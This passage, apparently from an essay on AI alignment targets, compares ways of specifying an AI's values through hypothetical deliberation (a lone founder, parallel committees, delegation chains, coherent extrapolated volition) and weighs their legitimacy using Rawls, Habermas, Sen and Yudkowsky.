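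Keeping the groups apart matters because every conversation has accidents, such as who speaks first. Averaging over separate groups reduces the effect of these accidents, just as averaging over copies reduces private error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the groups share an expected squared error of 0.3 after discussion, and that accidents independently add another 0.3 to each group's error. One group then has an error of 0.6, the average of four groups has an error of 0.375, and adding more groups brings the error closer to 0.3. If accidents add as much error to a discussion among twenty people as to one among five, splitting twenty people into four groups and averaging their results removes more than a third of the error.

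Researchers can measure errors in estimates of the Eiffel Tower's height because the true height is known, but they can't do the same for judgments about the moral importance of beetles. The nearest evidence is a later experiment, *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas and colleagues, 2019). Crowds of 3,288 and 582 people judged how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios, then tried to agree on an answer in groups of three. The groups that succeeded often included members with extreme views and low confidence, along with a highly confident moderate. These confident moderates had the most influence on the result.

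This shows how small groups come to agree on moral questions, but not whether they are right. A confident member with a moderate answer may have weighed both sides carefully or may just prefer the middle of the scale. If many just prefer the middle, groups would converge on moderate answers for reasons unrelated to the question, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. The result on factual questions therefore supports parallel groups mainly for the parts of the committee's work that members can check.

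Parallel groups don't need more people. Once the designers have specified five members, they can reuse the same five records in a hundred committees and vary the reading order or the seating. This may make the AI's task easier, because it only has to estimate how such committees tend to conclude, not what happened in one particular committee. Adding committees doesn't correct errors that all five members start with.

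The groups have to differ from one another to catch those errors. One forum writer suggested simulating a diverse range of civilizations, so that they don't all make the same mistakes, and then looking at the distribution of their philosophical conclusions. He also considered selecting the civilizations that are especially good at philosophy. That would help if it worked, but it depends on the judgment of whoever does the selecting. Someone who has never given insects moral weight may well judge a civilization that protects them to be bad at philosophy.

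Combining the groups' answers brings back every problem of the decision rule and can also let a minority view win. Suppose nine people form three groups of three, each group decides by majority, and the majority of groups wins. A view with only four supporters can win if two of them sit in one group and two in another. Splitting up also makes a vote without discussion slightly less accurate. If each person is independently right with probability 0.6, nine people voting together are right 73.3% of the time and three groups of three are right 71.6% of the time. Discussion within the groups has to improve accuracy enough to make up the difference.

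Designers can use parallel groups to rule out bad outcomes, even if the groups can't agree on the best one. Carlsmith expects hardly any of his possible idealized selves to want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they can, however much they disagree otherwise. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure can still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly. If ninety-five of a hundred committees condemn an outcome, the specification could exclude it even if they disagree about everything else. Such exclusions are a useful safeguard, but they don't give the AI a goal.

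### A founder with an unlimited guest list

The third arrangement starts with a founder, a single deliberator who can bring in copies or other people. The designers specify only Ann. If a question nobody foresaw comes up in year 400, she can recruit an expert on it. The designers don't have to write a decision rule for her recruits, because the output is whatever Ann, or the institution she sets up, finally returns.

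Of these arrangements, Carlsmith's "ghost civilization" gives the deliberator the most freedom. The lone ghost described earlier gets its own realm outside the world, with any technology it likes. It can copy itself, create new people and creatures, and talk at any length to actual and possible people from the past or future, whom it can also bring into the realm. It can try out changes to its own mind while other ghosts watch. It can then build an enormous brain, a parliament or a whole civilization, and at the end it reports what it values.

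Christiano told Carlsmith that the sections "Finding Earth" and "Extrapolation" in his 2012 proposal describe something a bit like this. The founder in that proposal begins alone with a computer, so she first has to find people to invite. If the laws of physics are computable, she can in principle run one short program after another and search the results for the planet she remembers, much as Leake and Persson's definition searches through computable universes for a file. She could then invite models of the people she finds there.

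This saves the designers from recording anyone else's brain, but it moves the work to Ann. She might find a planet that resembles Earth but has a slightly different history, and so invite the wrong Ben. She would also be simulating a great many lives to find a few colleagues. Carlsmith stipulates that nothing his ghost does has any moral significance in itself, but Ann can't, so she may reasonably worry about the people in the worlds she searches.

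Carlsmith trusts this civilization less than the lone ghost. He wonders whether its members will cooperate well and keep dangerous ideas from spreading, and he prefers to treat them as advisers he can ignore. The designers of a formal value specification can't ignore the civilization's conclusion, because they commit the AI to it before anyone knows what it is.

### Choosing who decides next

Christiano later described a form of recruiting that is closer to ordinary life. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal what it knows about the world). One section defines a utility function through a chain of delegation. A person living today chooses who should decide next, rather than judging distant futures herself. She might choose the person she will be tomorrow, after a good night's sleep. Whoever she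 chooses then chooses somebody in turn, and the chain continues until it reaches a person in a good position to judge.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave an everyday example. Someone with a hard philosophical problem who is cold, tired and busy should first get warm and rest. With more money, they might organize a conference and fly in experts. At each stage, they pass the difficult questions to someone better placed to answer them.

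Christiano gave two main reasons for preferring this to his 2012 scheme. First, the AI might be unable to reason about the abstract definition in that scheme. The delegation version instead requires the AI to predict people, which it should be good at, and to predict the future, which any AI capable of gaining power would have to do anyway. Second, and in his view more minor, the hypothetical people in the 2012 scheme live very differently from real people and might reach bad or merely different conclusions. In the new version, the people deliberating live in the real world, protected by their AI. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they had the job of defining the AI's values. They could still choose to hand a question to a digital process like the one from 2012.

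Christiano's questioner pointed out that a long chain may end with someone in a very unlikely future. An AI can gain power by predicting only likely futures, so it may be unable to predict what that person would say. Christiano answered that he wants to delegate to people very similar to those who will actually exist, partly because he is scared of very alien ones. Ann can therefore recruit a rested colleague, but the delegate with a galaxy-sized brain is too alien.

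The questioner also asked how the last person in the chain, busy with their own life, could give an opinion on what people should do today. One could copy that person into a virtual room and explain the situation, but the copy would then know the room wasn't real. Christiano would rather ask people only what they want their own future to look like.

That causes a problem if the AI has made an early mistake. Suppose it fails to gather resources, and people notice only at the end, when it can't give them what they ask for. The AI should then count that whole future as a failure and aim for a different one from the start, which Christiano calls backing up. But a person who grows wiser and sees a past mistake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would steer the AI toward a future in which that person never exists. People might also look for signs that a possible future is their own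 and favor it for that reason. Christiano had no clear solution, but he thought that many other proposals suffer even more from such problems, and that some avoid them only by being vague about what "values" means.

The advantage of delegation over an ordinary founder is that nobody has to stay in charge. Once Ann has chosen Ben, he makes the next choice, but he is in the chain only because Ann chose him.

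### Small steps and a cheap test

The best argument for a founder is that she can improve the process by the small steps that Christiano suggested for a single person, so nobody ever has to trust a creature they can't understand. But steps that each look fine can add up to a bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every version of Ann agrees with the previous one on 99% of important questions, and that the changes are independent and never reversed. After a hundred steps, the last version agrees with the first on only about 37% of those questions ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The first version might be appalled by the last, even though each version approved the next. She might also be wrong, since real moral progress could produce the same figure.

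Asking the last version doesn't settle the matter, because she will tend to approve of whatever changed her, like the reader of the egoist novel. Carlsmith argues that self-approval is too easy a test to pass. He compares defining the right process this way to defining the best voting procedure as whichever one the best voting procedure would elect.

A colleague who hasn't undergone the change can apply a stricter test, as a supervising copy would. But Ann chose the colleague, and her choice can weaken the test before it begins. Suppose that 30% of good candidates take insects seriously, and that Ann admits 20% of those candidates but 60% of the others, perhaps because the others strike her as more sensible. Only 12.5% of her recruits will then take insects seriously. The chance that a group of nine recruits contains nobody who does is 30%, compared with 4% if she had drawn the nine at random.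 (All these numbers are invented.)

Giving the recruits a say in later admissions doesn't necessarily help. If a randomly chosen member picks each newcomer and always picks somebody like-minded, the membership grows like a Pólya urn, which stays red if it starts with one red ball and no blue ones. Ann has to deliberately bring in somebody who disagrees with her, and she can do that only on questions she knows are open to disagreement.

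She also has power over people after she admits them. If she controls the computer, she can remove Ben if she finds him tiresome, and Ben knows it. The designers can reduce this power by making admissions permanent, or by letting the second member choose the third without Ann's consent. They can reserve some places for people drawn at random from the Earth she finds. They could even name the first two recruits themselves, although the result is close to a committee whose chair arrived before the other members. All these rules protect the recruits but make the arrangement somewhat less safe, because Ann may need to remove someone who turns out to be dangerous.

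*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that proposals of this kind replace the question of right and wrong with questions such as how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has useful intuitions. A founder improves on this because she can answer those questions herself once she knows more. But she has to make her first decisions before then, and they affect who will be there to criticize them. One commenter on Christiano's approach thought the participants need to know certain critical considerations before they start. For a founder, these should include how easily she will come to approve of whatever she becomes, since she has no colleague to remind her at first.

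## Who would have reason to accept the result

The people Ann might invite into her deliberation are all hypothetical. The eight billion people who will have to live with the AI take no part in it, and even if her conclusion is excellent, some of them will ask what gave her the right to reach it for them.

People might object to the result for three different reasons. The first is that nobody like them took part. The second is that the procedure was flawed, for example because the most stubborn member wore the others down or a fanatic extorted concessions. The third is that the outcome treats them unfairly, however the deliberators reached it.

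Ann alone does as badly as possible on inclusion. Her procedure is hard to fault, but only because she has no colleagues to bully or outvote, and whether the outcome is fair depends entirely on her. A thousand copies of Ann include nobody new. Even if they vote fairly among themselves, an outsider has little more reason to respect the result than to respect a decision one Ann made after more thought.

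A committee of five can include a few more kinds of people than a single deliberator, and its members may disagree as people outside do, so a fair procedure can give outsiders some reason to accept the result. But a committee can also be unfair in more ways than one person can, and it guarantees nothing to people who aren't on it.

### Can one person reason for everyone?

Ann's poor performance on inclusion matters only if other people's participation would have changed something. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes conditions under which it wouldn't. He asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know economics, psychology and any other relevant general facts, but not their own class, talents, generation or attitude to risk, or even what they want out of life. Each person therefore has to choose principles that would be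 acceptable whoever they turn out to be.

Nobody behind the veil knows what sets him apart, and all are equally rational and similarly placed, so an argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. We can therefore view their agreement from the standpoint of "one person selected at random". They also have no basis for bargaining, because nobody knows which terms would be better for him. Rawls imagines a referee who carries proposals between the parties, but says they don't need one.

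If Ann could deliberate behind the veil, the committee wouldn't need its other four members either. But the people behind Rawls's veil are ones he has defined. He expects real people who try to imitate them to be influenced by their own inclinations, and he treats how well anyone can play the part as a separate question. Ann comes from a brain recording that includes knowledge of whose brain it is. The designers could try to remove that knowledge, but if they also removed everything she wants out of life, little would remain of the person they chose.

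Rawls's parties agree because none of them knows who they are, and an outsider can trust their agreement because any of them might turn out to be him. Copies of Ann also seem to meet Rawls's conditions, since they are similarly placed and the same arguments convince them. But they agree because they are all Ann, and none of them could turn out to be the outsider, so he doesn't have the same reason to trust their agreement.

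Even behind the veil, people can favor their own generation. They know they are all alive at the same time, so they could refuse to save anything for later generations. To prevent this, Rawls assumes, among other things, that they care about their descendants. Any deliberator drawn from people now living has the same advantage over people not yet born.

### Habermas and the need for actual dialogue

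The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas denies that anyone can do this work alone. Blunden (2003) quotes his complaint that Kant "tacitly assumes" each of us can imagine being in everyone else's situation. That assumption might be reasonable where people lead similar lives, but where they don't, Ann's idea of how things look to Ben is still her idea, and she needs Ben to correct it. For Habermas (1998), agreement depends on a "nonsubstitutable" yes or no from each individual.

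Habermas, in *A Genealogical Analysis of the Cognitive Content of Morality*, lists the four most important features of a proper argument:

- It excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
- The participants mean what they say.
- Nothing coerces them, from outside or from within, so only the better reasons decide.

Ann trivially meets the second condition and may meet the third and fourth, but she fails the first. A committee of five also fails the first, because it excludes billions of people who could say something relevant about their own lives. After three hundred years in the same room, the committee may fail the other conditions too. Habermas's standard therefore gives designers a reason to add Ben, but it counts against any small committee almost as much as against Ann.

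Kędziora recounts the 1990s debate between Habermas and Rawls. One of Habermas's objections was that the parties behind the veil are rational egoists, who must protect other people's interest in justice without sharing it. Ann is better placed than Rawls's parties because she has a sense of justice and can ask what is fair to Ben, instead of only protecting herself in case she turns out to be him.

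How much Ann needs Ben depends on what his participation is for. If he is there to supply information about his life, she could in principle get it from books and interviews. But if his agreement matters in itself, research can't replace it, just as a surgeon still has to ask for a patient's consent even when she knows exactly what the patient would say.

### Sen and the views of outsiders

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that even if a whole society deliberated together, its members could be perfectly fair to each other and still share a prejudice. He calls impartiality "closed" if it considers only the group members' perspectives, and "open" if it also considers perspectives from outside. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) trace the idea to a 2002 article in which Sen drew on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer with no stake in the matter. Fraser (2014) writes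 in *Distant voices* that Sen uses the spectator to bring distant voices into moral deliberation and so prevent parochialism, but thinks Sen's reading of Smith is one-sided.

The veil of ignorance hides which member of society someone is, but it doesn't correct a belief that every member holds. If they all think insects don't matter, nobody behind the veil will consider the possibility of being an insect. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) replies that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for outside perspectives. In his full theory, people also test the chosen principles against their other moral judgments and defend them in public, so the veil isn't the only check on shared beliefs.

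Sen's distinction is useful to designers because it shows that people can be heard without having a vote. A group of five can't give everyone a vote, but it has time to read testimony from a million people, or to question models of people from distant countries and centuries, and so does Ann. But whoever has the votes also decides when to stop listening, and Ann will probably stop sooner than the group would when a voice strikes her as foolish.

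### How much of humanity fits into five seats

Input from outside the committee matters more when its members hold few distinct views. If 10% of people hold some view and the designers draw $n$ members at random, the chance that no member holds it is $0.9^n$.

| Random members | Nobody holds the view | A majority hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.00005 |

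A committee needs at least 29 randomly chosen members to bring the chance of missing a view that 10% of people hold below 5%. If only 1% of people hold the view, a randomly chosen committee of twelve has an 89% chance of missing it.

The last column shows that enlarging the group can reduce a minority's chance of getting its way. If one random person decides everything, the 10% minority has a one in ten chance of getting its way completely. With five members and a majority vote, its chance is less than one in a hundred unless it persuades somebody. A larger committee is more likely to hear the minority's case, so it suits minorities whose arguments become more convincing once people have heard them.

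The designers could reserve seats instead of relying on luck, but they would soon run out. Three yes-or-no divisions, such as rich or poor, religious or not, and urban or rural, produce eight combinations. If Chloe is the only member from a poor country, she can't speak for everyone there, since they disagree with each other too.

### Lottery, election, expertise or appointment

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, so nobody can say it favored the builders' friends. But it will sometimes pick people who hate abstract questions or who enjoy cruelty. If 2% of people are dangerously cruel (an invented figure), a random group of five will include at least one about 10% of the time. The designers can screen candidates first, but then whoever writes the screening test has much of the power the lottery was supposed to spread.

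Elected members would have a mandate from voters. However, elections work partly because voters can remove a government that disappoints them, which they couldn't do to a committee whose thousand years of deliberation are hypothetical. Elections also favor people who badly want to win, and a strong wish to be obeyed should disqualify a candidate.

Expertise is a good basis for choosing members when others can check the answers. A logician should have a say about whether an argument is valid, but her skill gives her no authority over how other people live. We also have no agreed test of moral expertise, so somebody has to decide who the experts are.

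By default, the builders will appoint the members, because they write the specification. They may know the candidates well, which helps them judge patience and steadiness. But outsiders have the most reason to distrust this method, since the builders can appoint themselves. One reasonable compromise is for the builders to publish a minimum standard of competence and decency, draw the members at random from the volunteers who meet it, and let outsiders strike names from the list.

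### Coherent extrapolated volition

All these methods leave nearly everyone out of the deliberation. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, would include every living human. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, could consider all the arguments, knew themselves better and had more self-control. The AI would act on these wishes to the extent that most people's wishes would predictably agree.

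In his simplest example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if he had looked inside. CEV applies the same reasoning to everyone's moral beliefs. Nearly everyone would presumably want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them. CEV need not work like a majority vote. A few people who care a lot can outweigh many who hardly care, so vegans shouldn't have to seize control of the AI to protect animals.

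This definition counts everyone but doesn't require them to talk to each other. CEV therefore comes much closer than a committee to meeting Habermas's demand for inclusion, but it does nothing to meet his demand for dialogue.

Yudkowsky counts all living humans mainly because they are the people who might otherwise fight over the AI. Alice may prefer her own extrapolated wishes to Bob's, but she can hardly persuade Carol and Dennis to share that preference unless they expect her wishes to be closer to their own. Counting everybody is a Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to settle on it.

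Yudkowsky would leave other mammals out of the count. Including them might be a mistake, and extrapolated animals might want something terrible. If most people would want animals to count after thinking it over, people's extrapolated wishes can correct the omission. The living could likewise decide to include the dead, who can't object in the meantime. He does include small children and uncontacted tribes, because they will live in the resulting future and only a jerk would ignore them.

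He notices that his first two arguments against including other mammals would also support counting only the people who build the AI. By that reasoning, the builders might be wrong to include everyone, they could include more people later, and other people's extrapolated wishes might be horrible. He doesn't exclude everyone else because that would be unfair to people who, unlike other mammals, could support the project or get angry about it.

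This seems to be the weakest part of his case. Neither uncontacted tribes nor non-human mammals can get angry about an AI project, and many of both will live in the resulting future. The distinction between them depends mostly on whom it feels shabby to ignore, and Ben may feel just as shabby about ignoring pigs. People not yet born also have to rely on the goodwill of the living, as they do on that of the parties in Rawls's original position.

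*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, which objected to a philosopher-sovereign, prefers CEV for its "more democratic flavor". But eight billion people are much harder to specify than five. Yudkowsky considers CEV far too hard for anyone's first attempt, partly because even phrases like "know more" are complicated and value-laden.

### Being in the room and being in the answer

Counting every living human doesn't guarantee an outcome that is fair to everyone. Yudkowsky imagines a case where 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would allow artificial people to be owned as slaves, provided they themselves were among the owners. The victims would not have been counted, because they didn't exist yet.

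In his tentative safeguard, the AI first works out everybody's CEV. The project's contributors, represented by their combined extrapolated wishes, then approve or reject the result but can't edit it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person that would disregard everyone else if it had the power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down safely. Giving a small group a veto is easier to justify than letting it write the goal, but most people still don't have a veto.

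Conversely, a single deliberator may decide that everyone should count. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* gives an example in a footnote. Its writer guesses that an AI acting on his own extrapolated wishes would do much the same as one acting on humanity's, perhaps because he would want to hand the decision over to humanity. Ann might likewise conclude, after deliberating for a thousand years, that the AI should give everyone's values equal weight.

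Membership still affects how likely a fair outcome is. In a group of five, a fair majority can outvote one or two selfish members, but all five face the temptation to favor the people present. To the extent that they share this error, adding members doesn't remove it.

Even if Ann decides that everyone counts, other people have a say only because she allowed it. They can be delighted with the outcome and still object that she was free to choose otherwise.

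### Whose fingerprints?

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* accepts that a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists to do it. But it argues that such a group, whether a company, a government or a nation, must not directly decide how the future goes. Locking in our morals would be a tragedy, just as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs two thousand years ago. The group should make the world safe and then pass the question to some process that leaves room for moral growth. If it does this properly, it shouldn't matter which group acts.

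This counts equally against whoever writes their own values into the AI, whether Ann or a committee, but less against a deliberator who only chooses the process that comes next.

A commenter on the essay replied that there is no neutral process to delegate the question to. People who start with different views can still disagree after reflection, and the standards by which we judge a process are themselves preferences. Whoever picks a good process shapes it with their own preferences, which the commenter thought was fine. A defender of the essay expected people to come to agree on questions like slavery, and saw little harm in disagreements like chocolate versus vanilla, since people can live differently.

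The commenter is surely right that somebody has to specify where the process starts. Even "let everyone decide" needs a definition of "everyone" and a way to combine their answers. But some starting points affect the result more than others, and designers can roughly measure this by asking how much the answer would change if they replaced Ann. If the AI predicts nearly the same conclusion for a nurse in Lagos and a priest in Lima as for Ann, choosing her made little difference. The test misses the influence of anything all three share, such as the library.

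Rawls has a related requirement that principles of justice contain no proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out one person. This rules out the principle that everyone must serve Pericles. A recording of Ann's brain is clearly such a description, so "do what Ann concludes" fails the test. Her conclusion could still pass if it treats her the same as everyone else.

### Can a hypothetical yes authorize anything?

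Even if the designers specified all eight billion people and the AI predicted that every one of them would agree, nobody would actually have agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to Rawls, arguing that hypothetical agreements don't bind people. If Ben would have sold Ann his bicycle for €200 yesterday, but she never asked, she can't just take it today and leave him the money.

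The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives the usual reply that Rawls's thought experiment helps people work out what their existing convictions commit them to, rather than creating new obligations. If its premises capture those convictions, people have reason to accept its conclusions whether or not they ever agree to them.

This reply helps Ann much less. Rawls's readers can follow his argument and check whether they share his premises, but nobody can follow her thousand years of thought. At best, her conclusion shows what she is committed to, and people who start from different convictions have no reason to think it follows from theirs.

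The AI will also use power over those people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that Rawls came to see disagreement between worldviews as effectively permanent, and asked how the use of collective power could be legitimate despite it. Rawls answered, in a passage Habermas quotes, that political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse". By this standard, a goal that only utilitarians could accept is illegitimate even if a large and varied committee chose it.

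Actual consent given beforehand can give people a stronger reason to accept the result. Two neighbors who agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute have to accept the ruling even if one of them hates it. People could likewise vote to adopt a specification before anyone knows its output. In principle, a referendum could give Ann alone a better mandate than a committee that nobody voted for.

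Yudkowsky hopes for early agreement of this kind. He imagines two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both could accept one that works out the mass from evidence. He admits that this is easier before the AI has given its answer. Each physicist presumably expects the AI to confirm their own figure, and can at least repeat the experiment if it doesn't. But someone who dislikes Ann's conclusion has no independent measurement to check it against.

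A vote also gives people who couldn't take part in it little reason to accept the result. Children and everyone born later would still have to live with the goal, and the only argument the voters could offer them is that the goal treats them fairly.
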